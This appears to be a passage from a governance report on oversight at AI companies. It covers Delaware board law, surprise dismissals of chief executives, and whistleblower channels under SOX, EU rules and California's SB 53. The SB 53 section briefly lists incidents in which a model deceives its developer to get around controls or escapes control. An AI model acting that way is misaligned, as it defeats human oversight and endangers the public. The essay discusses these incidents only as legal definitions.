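It is also harder to challenge a director's independence. Directors at listed companies are strongly presumed to be independent, and only "substantial and particularized facts" can rebut that presumption. *New Day, New Rules* (Micheletti, Parker and Rosenello, 2026) reports that a Court of Chancery judge ruled in *Ayers v. Foley* in June 2026 that the presumption applies beyond section 144. It is not yet clear how far the presumption will weaken the Zapata review, in which the company has to prove independence. Stockholders also have less access to evidence. Before suing, they can usually see minutes and directors' independence questionnaires, but they have to prove a compelling need to get emails. The Stanford ties came out during the lawsuit, when the plaintiffs could demand evidence from the other side.

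A stockholder of Clearway Energy soon challenged the new law. He claimed that the company had overpaid its majority stockholder for an asset tied to a wind project in Idaho, and that the legislature had unconstitutionally taken away the Court of Chancery's power to grant relief. The Delaware Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in *Rutledge v. Clearway* on 27 February 2026. It reasoned that the Court of Chancery can still hear such claims and that the legislature had only changed when a plaintiff can win, as Richards, Layton & Finger's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Section 144’s Statutory Safe Harbor Procedures* (2026) explains. The Supreme Court also let the law apply to past deals, except where someone had sued by 17 February 2025.

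### Do directors go easy on their colleagues?

A 1982 survey of about 20 cases found that all but one of the litigation committees had opposed the lawsuit. Largely because of this survey, many lawyers have long believed that such committees exist to clear the accused. But the survey used published court opinions, so it probably missed most cases that settled quietly, since these rarely produce an opinion.

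Myers (2009) instead searched companies' filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission from 1995 to 2004. He found 106 litigation committees and was able to determine what 97 of them decided. Of these, 58 sought to dismiss all claims, 29 settled at least one and 10 pursued at least one. Committees sought full dismissal in 74% of the cases that led to published opinions and 54% of the others, so the older survey probably exaggerated the problem.

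The count favors committees because Myers recorded a settlement even if the committee settled one claim with one defendant and dropped the rest. But the amounts recovered suggest that the committees' actions were more than token. The company's median recovery was 0.75% of its value when the committee pursued claims, 0.25% when it settled them, and zero when it sought dismissal and the case settled anyway. We would expect this pattern if committees pursued the strong cases and dropped the weak ones, though a committee's decision can also affect how much a case is worth.

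*An Empirical Study of Special Litigation Committees*, a larger study by Krishnan, Davidoff Solomon and Thomas, reached a less favourable conclusion. It examined 384 uses of these committees between 1990 and 2015. The committees recommended dismissal in 43% of cases and settling or pursuing claims in only 12%, yet 40% of cases ended in a settlement, with a median value of about $6 million. The researchers see this gap between recommendations and outcomes as a sign that the committees were strongly biased towards management.

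Part of the gap may come from how the researchers counted. In 40% of the cases the committee never filed a report, and a committee that helps to settle a case has less reason to write one. Their comparison between states is more persuasive. In states where courts reviewed committees least closely, the committees recommended dismissal more often and large settlements were rarer. The comparison assumes that cases were similar from state to state, which is somewhat doubtful because the researchers think defence lawyers take advantage of the differences between courts.

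Lawyers call the objection behind these studies structural bias. Even honest directors may be lenient toward other directors, because they tend to have similar careers and friends and may find it easy to imagine being sued themselves. Appointing newcomers helps, but the accused may have a say in choosing them. At Zapata, the remaining directors, some of whom were defendants, appointed the newcomers, and at Oracle, two of the accused had recruited both professors to the board.

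Defenders of special committees reply that many derivative suits are weak, so a high dismissal rate proves little, and that outside directors care about their reputations. The comparison between states suggests a better reply, that directors judge their colleagues more strictly when they expect a sceptical judge to review their work. But that review requires someone who can sue. OpenAI's nonprofit had no stockholders to bring a derivative suit over Altman's reinstatement, so its committee never had to prove its independence in one.

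Both studies are about lawsuits, so they don't show whether committees that negotiate deals get better terms. The NetSuite committee did bargain hard, but it is only one example.

### Where a committee's power ends

In 2018 the Redstone family's holding company, National Amusements, held about 80% of the votes at the broadcaster CBS but only about 10% of its economic value. Shari Redstone, who controlled National Amusements, wanted CBS to merge with Viacom, which the family also controlled. CBS gave the question to a committee of five independent directors, who decided against the merger on 13 May.

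The members feared that Redstone would replace directors and force the merger through. They therefore planned to ask the board to issue new voting shares to every stockholder, which would cut her share of the votes to 17%. The plan would take effect only if the courts approved. They also asked the Court of Chancery to stop her from interfering before the board could meet. About an hour before the hearing, National Amusements told the court that it had changed CBS's bylaws so that issuing the shares would need approval from 90% of the directors at two meetings at least 20 business days apart. Three of the 14 directors were National Amusements' own, enough to block the plan.

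In *CBS Corporation, et al. v. National Amusements, Inc., et al* (Bouchard, 2018), the judge refused to restrain her. He thought the committee had a plausible claim, but that the court could later undo an improper removal of directors or an unfair merger. Precedent also gave a controlling stockholder the right to move first to protect its control. In one of the cases he cited, a court had criticised a board for keeping a controlling stockholder "in the dark" about a similar plan. The two sides had settled by October (Kotler and McDonald, 2018, *Lessons from the CBS-NAI Dispute, Part IV*), and CBS and Viacom merged the following year.

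The committee could turn down a deal, but it could not stop Redstone from changing who sat on the board. Courts sometimes protect a committee's work after such a change. A special committee at WeWork, the office-rental company, sued its investor SoftBank for abandoning a $3 billion offer to buy stockholders' shares. After a change of control, the board formed another committee, which tried to drop the case. In 2020 the Court of Chancery reviewed that attempt much as it would under Zapata, according to Shearman & Sterling's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Applies Zapata To Assess New Board*. Morris James reports that the court refused to let the new committee drop the case.

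### Why a risky model release usually falls outside these rules

Delaware's rules cover self-dealing, in which someone uses a position of power to gain at the company's expense. Releasing an AI model to customers is usually not self-dealing in law. A chief executive whose shares rise after a launch gains along with the other shareholders, so the private benefit that makes a director conflicted under section 144 is usually missing. That executive could count as disinterested and vote for the release, even with billions of dollars at stake.

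Sometimes the executive would have a private stake, such as a bonus that depends on the launch date or shares in a company that will be the model's main customer. But most of the pressures that worry people about AI releases, including competition, revenue and the hope of a higher share price, affect the whole company. Excluding conflicted directors doesn't help much when every director has the same incentive. Stockholders could still sue a board that ignored a known danger. The Oracle plaintiffs made a claim like this against the directors who hadn't sold shares, and had to allege indifference so extreme that it amounted to bad faith.

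The remedies don't fit well either. Self-dealing mostly costs stockholders money, which a court can order someone to repay. Bouchard refused to act against Redstone partly because the court could repair the harm later. If a released model helped someone carry out a deadly attack, no later judgment could repair that, and most of the victims couldn't bring a derivative suit because they wouldn't be stockholders.

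Special committees are also slow. Oracle's took about four months to agree on a price for NetSuite, and the litigation committees in Myers's study reached a decision an average of about a year and a half after the first lawsuit. A board that wanted a special committee to check releases would have to form it before any dispute arose and give it its own technical experts, direct access to test results and explicit power to refuse a release. Delaware law lets a board do this, but section 144 does not require it. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is roughly this kind of standing body. It is a committee of the nonprofit's board and may order a halt to a release.

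## Can a board act without warning the chief executive and still be fair?

In Delaware, a board can usually dismiss its chief executive without warning, as long as the directors don't deceive anyone to do it. Such a dismissal is lawful but not necessarily fair. Courts mostly consider whether the directors followed the company's rules and acted honestly, so an executive who never had a chance to respond may still lose in court. OpenAI's directors had the power to remove Altman as they did, but WilmerHale criticised them for not giving him a chance to respond. A board that needs to act without warning can be fairer by suspending the executive first and holding a hearing before it makes a final decision.

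### What notice a director gets

An ordinary Delaware board acts at a meeting or by the written consent of every director. Directors who want to remove a chief executive on the board therefore need a meeting, unless their rules let a majority act by written consent, as OpenAI's did.

Regular meetings take place on dates the board has already fixed, so nobody has to send directors a separate notice or tell them what will come up. For any additional meeting, called a special meeting, every director must receive whatever notice the bylaws require, including a fair account of the business if the bylaws call for one. The Court of Chancery explained in 1915 that notice is required because each director has a right to consult the others and be heard, and an absent director might have changed the others' minds.

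A chief executive without a board seat has no right to notice of board meetings, but one who is also a director must get the same notice as the other directors. If the notice accurately says that a special meeting is about the chief executive's future, it reveals the plan. This matters most when the chief executive has the power to change the board. For example, a chief executive who is also the controlling stockholder and learns on Monday of a vote planned for Wednesday can remove a hostile director on Tuesday.

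### Four rulings on surprise

Laster (2026), a judge on Delaware's Court of Chancery, reviews how the state's courts have dealt with this question in *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas*. He thinks his own court got several of the cases wrong.

In *Koch v. Stearn* (1992), a company was running out of money. An outside director, Koch, offered to invest $2 million if the chief executive, Stearn, resigned. Stearn controlled most of the votes. Another director called a special meeting for the next morning, citing the company's "dire financial condition", and sent every director except Stearn draft resolutions to remove him. The other three directors voted him out. The court ruled that they had tricked him into attending. Had he seen the drafts, he could have replaced one of the three and blocked his removal. Stearn resigned while the case was on appeal, and the Delaware Supreme Court vacated the ruling.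 It no longer had force as precedent, but later judges still relied on it.

*VGS v. Castiel* (2000) involved a limited liability company with three managers. One of them, Castiel, controlled 75% of the votes and could replace a manager at will. The other two signed a written consent that merged the company into a new corporation, and one of them put in $10 million and took control. The operating agreement let two managers act this way without telling the third. The court still held that they owed Castiel notice, even if he would have used it to defeat a plan they sincerely thought was best for the company.

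In *Adlerstein v. Wertheimer* (2002), Adlerstein was an executive who held over 70% of the votes in a company that could not meet its payroll. The two other directors privately negotiated a rescue with an investor who insisted that he leave. They handed him the terms at a special meeting, outvoted him, issued the shares that ended his control, and dismissed him. The court accepted that they had acted in good faith and that no bylaw entitled him to an agenda in advance, but it undid the deal because they had kept him uninformed to stop him from using his votes.

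*Klaassen v. Allegro* (2014) had the opposite outcome. Klaassen had founded Allegro, a maker of energy-trading software, and still held most of its common stock. By mid-October 2012 the other four directors had agreed to replace him at the regular meeting on 1 November. They didn't tell him because they worried about what he might do while he still had access to the company's intellectual property, bank accounts and employees. They needed the company's general counsel at the meeting to carry out the dismissal, and one of them emailed Klaassen a false reason for the lawyer's attendance.

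In *Klaassen v. Allegro Development, et al* (Jacobs, 2014), the Delaware Supreme Court held that the directors owed Klaassen no warning because they had dismissed him at a regular meeting. The false email was a more serious problem, but Klaassen had lost his right to complain about it. He had helped his successor settle in, negotiated a consulting job and joined the committee that set executives' pay. He did not challenge the dismissal until the following June.

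### Void, voidable and the line between silence and deceit

That last point depended on the difference between void and voidable acts. A void act never has legal effect, and nothing done later can validate it. A voidable act stands unless a court sets it aside, which the court may refuse to do if the person complaining has behaved as though they accepted the act. Klaassen argued that deception made his dismissal void. The court held that it was voidable at most, and overruled the earlier cases to the extent they said otherwise.

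A deceptive dismissal is voidable rather than void, so the executive has to object promptly and consistently. If it were void, an ousted executive could wait years, see how the company did, and then claim to have been in charge all along. Jacobs left open whether a board's action is void when it breaks an express notice rule in the bylaws, so a board should follow those rules exactly.

The Delaware Supreme Court distinguished silence from deceit more clearly in a case where the plotter was a former chief executive. QLess, which makes software for managing queues, had removed its founder, Alex Bäcker, after an investigation into staff complaints. He remained a director. The day before a board meeting in November 2019, an independent director resigned, which left Bäcker and his father with two of the three filled seats. Bäcker secretly began preparing resolutions to fire his successor and take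 back the job. He also asked the successor to send out the board papers "so that we may all do our homework". The third director attended, which gave the Bäckers the quorum they needed.

In *Backer v. Palisades Growth Capital* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2021), the court upheld a decision to undo everything the Bäckers had done. They were free to say nothing about their plans for a regular meeting, but Bäcker made statements implying that the published agenda was real. The court also warned that an omission can deceive, particularly when the notice of a special meeting leaves out the meeting's main business.

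Laster reads this case as ending any right to extra warning for an executive who could reshape the board. In his view, a chief executive gets the same notice as other directors, and the only other question is whether someone deceived them. He regards *Koch*, *VGS* and *Adlerstein* as overruled. He is probably right about where the law is heading, but the Delaware Supreme Court has never said that those cases are overruled. In *Bäcker*, it described *Koch* and *Adlerstein* as examples of deception, though Laster can't find any deception in their facts.

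A board facing a chief executive with a controlling stake should therefore act at a regular meeting if it can. If it has to call a special meeting, it should list the executive's position as a topic in the notice and accept that this gives some warning. Two rulings that Laster contrasts fit this advice. In the 2024 ruling, directors lawfully raised a chief executive's dismissal at a regular meeting whose agenda he had written. In the 2025 ruling, the notice of a special meeting mentioned expanding an officer-director's duties but not the possible removal of two directors from their jobs as officers. Directors should also decide beforehand what to say if the executive asks whether their job is safe. They can decline to answer, but a false reassurance could get the whole decision overturned.

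### Can the board keep its legal advice from one director?

Directors planning to remove a chief executive will want legal advice, and the chief executive may ask to see it. Privilege normally keeps a client's legal advice confidential from outsiders, but a chief executive who sits on the board isn't an outsider. When a company's lawyer advises the board, each director is in effect a joint client.

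*Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013) is the usual authority. Kalisman was a director of Morgans Hotel Group and led the firm that was its largest stockholder. The rest of the board worked on a recapitalisation without him, and he sued for the documents, including legal advice. The Court of Chancery held that a company generally can't assert privilege against its own director, and recognised three exceptions:

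- the directors agreed in advance that the company could withhold the advice;
- the board openly appointed a special committee, which hired its own lawyers;
- the director and the company had become such clear opponents that the director could no longer reasonably expect to be the lawyer's client.

None of these fits a secret plan well. The committee has to be formed openly, and a director who doesn't know about a dispute may still reasonably expect to share in the advice. The court later blocked the recapitalisation for a time, partly because the board had approved it at a meeting called without adequate notice.

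It is safer for the independent directors to hire a law firm that has never acted for the company or the chief executive, and to record that it advises only them. Allegro's outside directors had their own lawyers, who drafted the resolution removing Klaassen. Having separate lawyers strengthens the directors' claim to privilege but does not guarantee it, particularly if the company pays the bill, so they should write every email assuming the chief executive may one day read it.

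### A suspension that held

The Market Basket case, which Laster decided, is the closest parallel to OpenAI among those the directors won. The grocery chain has about $8 billion in annual revenue and more than 30,000 employees, many of them fiercely loyal to its chief executive, Arthur Demoulas. When an earlier board fired him in 2014, employees walked out, customers boycotted the shops, and the company nearly went bankrupt before he returned as part of a buyout.

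By 2023 Demoulas's three sisters, who together held about 60% of the shares, had elected a majority of independent directors. He had no board seat. In August 2024 the directors gave him a written list of five issues, including providing budgets, getting approval for large projects and planning for a successor from outside his immediate family. He made little progress on it. In January 2025 he asked each director in turn whether they would fire him.

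That April two people told the directors that Demoulas's lieutenants were pressing staff to choose sides. Demoulas also had the company pay employees $15 million in bonuses to thank them for their support in 2014, and did not tell the board. The directors concluded that he was preparing another walkout. One director, Bill Shea, was close to Demoulas, so in May the others formed an executive committee that excluded Shea. The committee suspended Demoulas, his two main lieutenants and three of his relatives, all with pay, pending an investigation.

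The investigators interviewed Demoulas, the directors and two dozen current and former employees. In September they reported that Demoulas had refused reasonable requests from the board and had at least condoned plans for a walkout. After mediation failed, he skipped a meeting to which the board had invited him, and the directors then dismissed him. Laster upheld both the suspension and the dismissal in April 2026. He found that the directors had rational grounds for excluding Shea, but warned that a committee may be acting unfairly if it shuts out a director for a long time and does the whole board's work.

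Goodwin's *There's Only One Boss* (2026) points out that the directors' patience helped them in court. They had raised specific complaints in writing and waited months for a response. But the ruling does not show that the process was impartial, because Demoulas had to meet the high bar of proving that they acted in bad faith or without due care. The law firm that ran the investigation had already advised the directors on the suspension and later represented them at trial. In the *Market Basket Answer and Counterclaim* (2025), Demoulas called its work a "sham investigation". The judge disagreed about the directors' motives, but the accusation would have been much harder to believe if a separate firm had run the investigation.

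The directors also had advantages that OpenAI's directors lacked. Holders of most of the shares supported them, and no partner had offered to hire the entire staff. So the case is good evidence that a suspension can hold, but weaker evidence that one would have held at OpenAI.

### Keeping the plan secret

A leak is less likely when fewer people know. At Allegro, the directors told the general counsel and the finance chief about the decision only minutes before they told Klaassen. A board can also give people separate tasks without explaining the whole plan, as long as it doesn't lie to them about what they're doing.

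Before discussing anything sensitive, a board should find out who takes its minutes, who can open its files and who runs the email system. Market Basket's corporate secretary was Demoulas's personal lawyer, and she testified that she generally drafted the minutes to protect management. The directors replaced her with their own lawyer for the session on the list of issues. She later sent confidential board papers to one of Demoulas's associates while the two sides were in mediation.

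The board should also have someone outside the executive's chain of command copy the relevant records before the executive learns of the inquiry. At an AI company, these would include test results and records of who approved what. Once the executive knows, the board can send a formal instruction not to delete anything. A board can preserve what is on the company's systems, but it usually needs a court's help to reach a private phone. Demoulas and his lieutenants got temporary phones shortly after their suspension, and in the lawsuit he at first disclosed only his personal one.

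Finally, one person should speak for the board from an agreed text, because repeating rumours about the chief executive makes a later hearing look like a formality. All three Market Basket directors talked to the press, and one repeated a rumour that Demoulas would rather "burn it all down" than lose control. The director admitted at trial that he could not remember who had told him.

### How leak control becomes abuse

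The computer maker Hewlett-Packard is the standard cautionary example. In 2005 and 2006 its chair, Patricia Dunn, had investigators look for the source of leaks from the board to journalists. They used "pretexting", posing as directors and reporters to get private call records from phone companies. The records pointed to a director, George Keyworth, who admitted talking to a reporter.

When Dunn brought the findings to the board in May 2006, another director, Tom Perkins, resigned in protest. The methods became public that September, and Dunn and Keyworth left the board. California brought criminal charges against Dunn and four others, though a court dismissed hers in 2007. The company paid $14.5 million to settle the state's civil claims.

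The investigators had found the right person, and the leaks were a breach of trust. But Dunn chaired the board they were investigating, and nobody independent of her approved their methods. The company's lawyers were closely involved, so putting a lawyer in charge was not enough protection. A better rule is to search only the company's own systems, under a written scope that an outside lawyer has approved, and to leave journalists and private accounts alone. This will miss some leakers, but a board that wants to discipline an executive for dishonesty should not get its evidence by impersonating people.

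### From surprise to a hearing

The following order keeps the surprise short and puts the hearing before the final decision.

1. Secure the evidence. This protects against deletion and against witnesses who later change their accounts. It fails if the person copying the files warns the executive, or if the board collects so much that it is plainly searching for any excuse.

2. Suspend the executive with pay for a fixed period, and say publicly only that an inquiry is under way. The executive can then no longer use the job to pressure staff or push through the disputed decision. An interim leader must already have agreed to serve and to defend the suspension. Market Basket's directors sounded out a possible stand-in four months ahead, but their announcement cited "credible allegations" of a planned walkout, which was hardly neutral. The suspension lasted over three months, and Demoulas's side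 used the time to campaign against them.

3. Give the executive the allegations in writing within days, with dates and examples. A vague charge such as a lack of candour is almost impossible to answer. The main danger here is exposing a witness, so the board may have to describe an incident without saying who reported it. If it removes too much, the executive is back to answering a vague charge.

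4. Hear the answer. Someone who did not build the case should question the executive and check the account with the people it mentions. This protects against unchecked claims like those in Sutskever's memo. It fails if the directors have already staked their reputations on a guilty verdict.

5. Decide, and write down the reasons. Reasons force the directors to separate what they can prove from what they suspect, and give staff and investors something to judge. Lawyers may advise saying little in case of a lawsuit, and the explanation can then end up as empty as OpenAI's first announcement.

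6. Allow a review. Section 225 of Delaware's corporation law lets an officer or director ask the Court of Chancery who lawfully holds an office. Market Basket's directors filed such a case themselves, and the ruling came about seven months after the dismissal. The court will catch deception and bad faith but rarely an honest mistake. A company could add a quick review by an outside arbitrator, though reinstating someone whom the board no longer trusts may not work.

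The suspension carries the most risk. It can look like a finding of guilt however carefully the board words it, and important staff may leave before the hearing. A board should use it when the executive could destroy evidence, punish witnesses or cause serious harm within days. If none of these is likely, the board can show the executive the complaints and ask for an answer.

### Is ambush always corrosive?

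The best-known critic of surprise board action is Leo Strine, the judge in the 2003 Oracle case, who later became Delaware's chief justice. In *OptimisCorp v. Waite* (2016), eight directors of a physical therapy company had dismissed its chief executive and tried to cancel his contractual right to choose a majority of the board, after an investigation found that he had sexually harassed someone. Strine upheld the ruling in the directors' favour, but he did not want to encourage factions to develop "Pearl Harbor-like plans". In his view, Delaware law values the collaboration that comes when the whole board deliberates with the same information.

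He also worries that directors who meet in secret hear only each other, so nobody corrects their mistakes. If they succeed, the remaining directors will probably share less, having learned that colleagues may be plotting. OpenAI's experience supports at least the first point.

Laster replies that a duty to warn would mostly protect executives who have the means to resist dismissal. Many bylaws let the chief executive call a meeting of stockholders. If executives with that power were owed extra notice, a board could not dismiss one without first giving them time to try to replace the directors, however few shares they owned. He also thinks "faction" is an odd word for eight of nine directors acting on an investigation's findings, especially as the executive had expected the vote and prepared to fight it.

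Laster is more persuasive about dismissal, since requiring a warning would give the most powerful executives the most protection. Strine's objection is stronger when directors lie, or when they use a surprise meeting to take away someone's contractual rights. It is also a good reason to limit what the board keeps secret. Demoulas and Klaassen both knew for months that their boards were unhappy, and directors had told each of them that he could lose his job, but neither knew the date. Altman, by contrast, seems to have learned of the case against him and the decision at the same time.

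Telling an executive about the complaints early has a drawback too. Demoulas had eight months between receiving the list and paying the bonuses, and the directors believed he was using the money to prepare for a fight.

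## How can a report reach overseers without passing through the accused?

When Sutskever wanted to warn OpenAI's independent directors about Altman, he had to improvise with a memo and disappearing email. A reporting channel gives employees a fixed route to an oversight body. Its designers have to decide who receives a report, who else can see it, and who triages it by judging how serious it is and deciding who should investigate. They also have to decide what happens when one of those people is the accused, and when the reporter may go outside the company.

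Suppose a safety evaluator at an AI company finds that a new model gives substantial help with making a biological weapon. A week later she sees that the slides sent to the board show much lower risk scores than hers. Her manager, the head of safety or the chief executive could have changed the scores. There may be an innocent explanation, such as a second round of tests she didn't know about.

### The audit committee

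After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Section 301 requires companies listed on American stock exchanges to have an audit committee of independent directors, who can't take consulting or advisory fees from the company. The committee must set up procedures for complaints about accounting and auditing, including a way for employees to raise concerns confidentially and anonymously. The committee can hire its own lawyers at the company's expense.

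Section 301 directs reports to a committee that the chief executive doesn't run, but it lets each company choose the route. If a compliance officer who answers to the chief executive reads the reports first, that officer can decide what the committee hears. A committee could prevent this fairly cheaply by having an outside hotline firm send every report about senior management straight to the committee's chair. Section 301 also sets no deadlines and doesn't require anyone to tell the reporter what happened.

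The evaluator's complaint is about safety tests, not accounting, so section 301 doesn't oblige the committee to take it. A company can accept complaints on other subjects through its hotline, and an AI company has good reason to.

### Europe's deadlines and the AI Office

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive requires companies with at least 50 workers to have an impartial person or department follow up reports. They must acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgement. Only authorised staff may know who the reporter is, unless the reporter consents or the law requires disclosure. The accused keep the presumption of innocence and the right to be heard, and their identity stays confidential during the investigation.

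An impartial department may still depend on the accused for its budget. The directive deals with this mainly by letting people report directly to a public authority, which has the same deadlines as the company but can take up to six months to give feedback in justified cases. It also protects people who go public in a few situations, such as when the danger is imminent or when an authority might let someone destroy the evidence.

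One such authority is the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. In November 2025 it opened a tool for whistleblowers. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes a secure inbox where the office's staff can question a reporter who remains anonymous. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and board members as eligible users. The office promises to acknowledge a report within seven working days and to say within fourteen whether it can handle the case. Feedback should follow within three months, or six in exceptional cases. People without a professional connection to a provider can file an ordinary complaint, but the European Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* requires a name and contact details.

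Three staff members receive all reports sent through the EU AI Office's whistleblowing channel, and they need the reporter's consent to share identifying details with third parties, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025). The initiative (AIWI) is a nonprofit that supports insiders at AI companies. It gave the office some advice on the channel, so its favourable view is not fully independent, and it acknowledges that it can't verify how the protections work in practice.

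The evaluator could use this tool from California without anyone at her company handling the report. But EU law would not protect her if the company identified and dismissed her. Even people with European contracts had to rely mainly on confidentiality until 2 August 2026, when the directive was due to start covering breaches of the AI Act.

### What California's SB 53 requires

Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that these laws left them unprotected, because the risks that worried them weren't yet illegal (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, partly fills this gap.

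The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or begun training a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates' revenue, are "large frontier developers" and have extra duties. Outsiders cannot always tell which companies qualify. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* counted OpenAI as the only publicly known large frontier developer.

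SB 53's special protections belong to a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The statute lists four kinds of incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and this causes injury, death or property loss;
- a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and someone is hurt or killed;
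- outside a test designed to provoke it, a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

A covered employee can report two things if she has reasonable cause to believe what she reports. One is "a specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" that results from a catastrophic risk. The other is a violation of SB 53's transparency rules, which forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk and require large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks.

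A risk counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could foreseeably kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by committing a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. Information already publicly available in much the same form doesn't count.

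A covered employee can take her report to California's Attorney General, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. The company may not retaliate or use a contract to stop her. It must also tell covered employees about these rights, for example through a permanent workplace notice or a yearly written notice.

Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for covered employees who believe in good faith that they have something to report on either subject. The company must update the reporter every month on its investigation and the actions it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, but it need not share them with an officer or director who is accused of wrongdoing in the report.

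That exclusion is useful but narrow. SB 53 doesn't forbid the company from showing the report to the accused officer, and it doesn't specify who should open reports or decide whether to investigate, so the officer's deputy could do both. The exclusion also works only if the reporter knows whom to accuse. The evaluator doesn't know who changed her scores, so that person could receive her report along with the other officers. And if the board sees reports only once a quarter, the company could release the model before any independent director reads her report.

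If the company retaliates, she can sue. She has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to her treatment. The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence, a much stricter standard, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate, independent reasons. While the case continues, a court can grant a temporary order and must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other covered employees into silence. An appeal doesn't suspend the order. If she wins, she can also recover reasonable legal fees.

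The Institute for Law & AI puts the maximum fine for retaliation at $10,000 per violation, compared with $1 million for breaking the transparency rules.

### The narrow class and the high threshold

The institute's main criticism is that it is unclear exactly who is covered. "Covered employee" could include everyone who works on information security or only part of the safety team, depending on how broadly it is read. The law protects neither contractors, whom AI companies often hire to test models, nor firms that provide outside evaluations. Winshell (2025) writes in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility.

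The institute also calls the threshold of more than 50 casualties unprecedented in whistleblower law. New York, for example, protects reports about a danger to even one person. An employee has to estimate the scale of a disaster that has never happened, and may stay silent if her estimate falls below the threshold. Hundreds of deaths may not qualify if they would occur in separate incidents, and a cyberattack of any size would not qualify if a person directed the model to carry it out.

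Some arguments support these limits. The institute accepts that people who manage these risks are best placed to judge them, so their reports should be better informed. An analysis for the California Legislature presents SB 53 as a deliberately "light-touch" law, much narrower than the bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. A broader bill might also have been vetoed. A high threshold also helps keep speculative reports from overwhelming officials with little AI expertise, and sensitive details about weapons leave the company less often.

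The narrow class matters less when a company has broken the law, because California's general whistleblower statute protects any employee who reports the violation. These arguments support restricting what goes to the state much more strongly than restricting who can use a company's internal channel. An extra internal report adds little burden, and opening the channel to everyone makes it harder to guess who wrote a report.

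The law probably covers the evaluator if she is an employee, since she tests for one of the dangers it names, but probably not if she is a contractor. The company broke the transparency rules if it repeated the false scores from the altered slides in the safety report it must publish with a new model, because that was a false statement to the public. If only the board saw the scores, she could argue that the company failed to follow its framework, which must describe how it reviews test results before a release. She could also report the biological danger itself.

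It isn't clear what the Attorney General could do with the whistleblower's report. The institute finds no clear mandate for that office to intervene unless someone has broken the law. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) treats an agency with the power to act as at least as important as protection for the whistleblower.

### What the companies have published

Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the Compliance team runs an anonymous "Integrity Line" for employees and contractors. The company says it can't access the metadata that would identify an anonymous reporter. It also tells staff they may go to an outside authority, including Congress or the California Attorney General, without informing OpenAI first.

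Compliance's classification of the report determines the next steps. If it classifies the report as misconduct, the company aims to acknowledge it within two business days. The company also checks the proposed investigators for conflicts of interest and normally gives an update within 30 days. It may notify the board's audit committee if the allegations are serious. The investigator takes the findings to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome, which is a weak point if that manager is close to the accused.

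For an AI safety concern, Compliance consults experts and may pass the matter to senior leaders, an internal safety advisory group or the SSC. It does this to check that the right people are deciding with enough information. Under the policy, this is not a formal investigation. The evaluator's report fits both categories. She should state plainly that someone may have falsified a record, because a report that reads like a disagreement about risk might never be assigned an investigator.

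AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) rates OpenAI's policy as the most comprehensive that any leading AI company has published. But AIWI notes that the policy doesn't commit OpenAI to SB 53's monthly updates or quarterly reports to directors, and has no separate procedure for accusations against senior leaders. The policy also doesn't give a dissatisfied reporter a direct route to the SSC. OpenAI may do some of this in practice, but an employee deciding whether to trust the channel can't tell whether it does.

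Anthropic's published whistleblowing policy covers only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities. In the version that AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) describes, anonymous reports go through an outside platform to the Responsible Scaling Officer (Jared Kaplan at the time), and reports about that officer go to the company's president. This works if Kaplan is the accused, but it is much less reassuring if the accused is the chief executive, Dario Amodei, because the president, Daniela Amodei, is his sister. A family tie like this can disqualify a director from voting on a transaction. A named independent director would be a better recipient for reports about either sibling.

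Google DeepMind had not published its whistleblowing policy by late January 2026, according to AIWI. An evaluator there would have to rely on internal documents to find out who would read her report.

### Can she tell an outside evaluator?

Employees can report a concern to an independent firm that the company has hired to check its tests, but doing so is risky. OpenAI confirmed on 9 October 2026 that it had fired three safety researchers. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said the company had told him it was because of how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate a security incident (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). Korbak said that talking to METR was his job. Another, Mikita Balesni, says he was told he had spoken too much to outside safety organisations, according to *The White House wants AI companies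 to police themselves* by Koch (2026), who leads AIWI and advocates for whistleblowers.

OpenAI said the three had broken clear rules on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It has not published enough detail for outsiders to judge. But someone in Korbak's role has a weak legal position, because SB 53 does not list outside evaluators as recipients and OpenAI's policy treats unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct. A board that hires an evaluator should state in the contract that staff may tell the evaluator about suspected tampering, and should name a director whom the evaluator can contact without going through management.

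### When every recipient is implicated

Suppose the chief executive ordered the change, the head of safety made it, and the head of compliance reports to the chief executive. Then every internal route that begins with management fails, no matter how well the software hides the evaluator's name.

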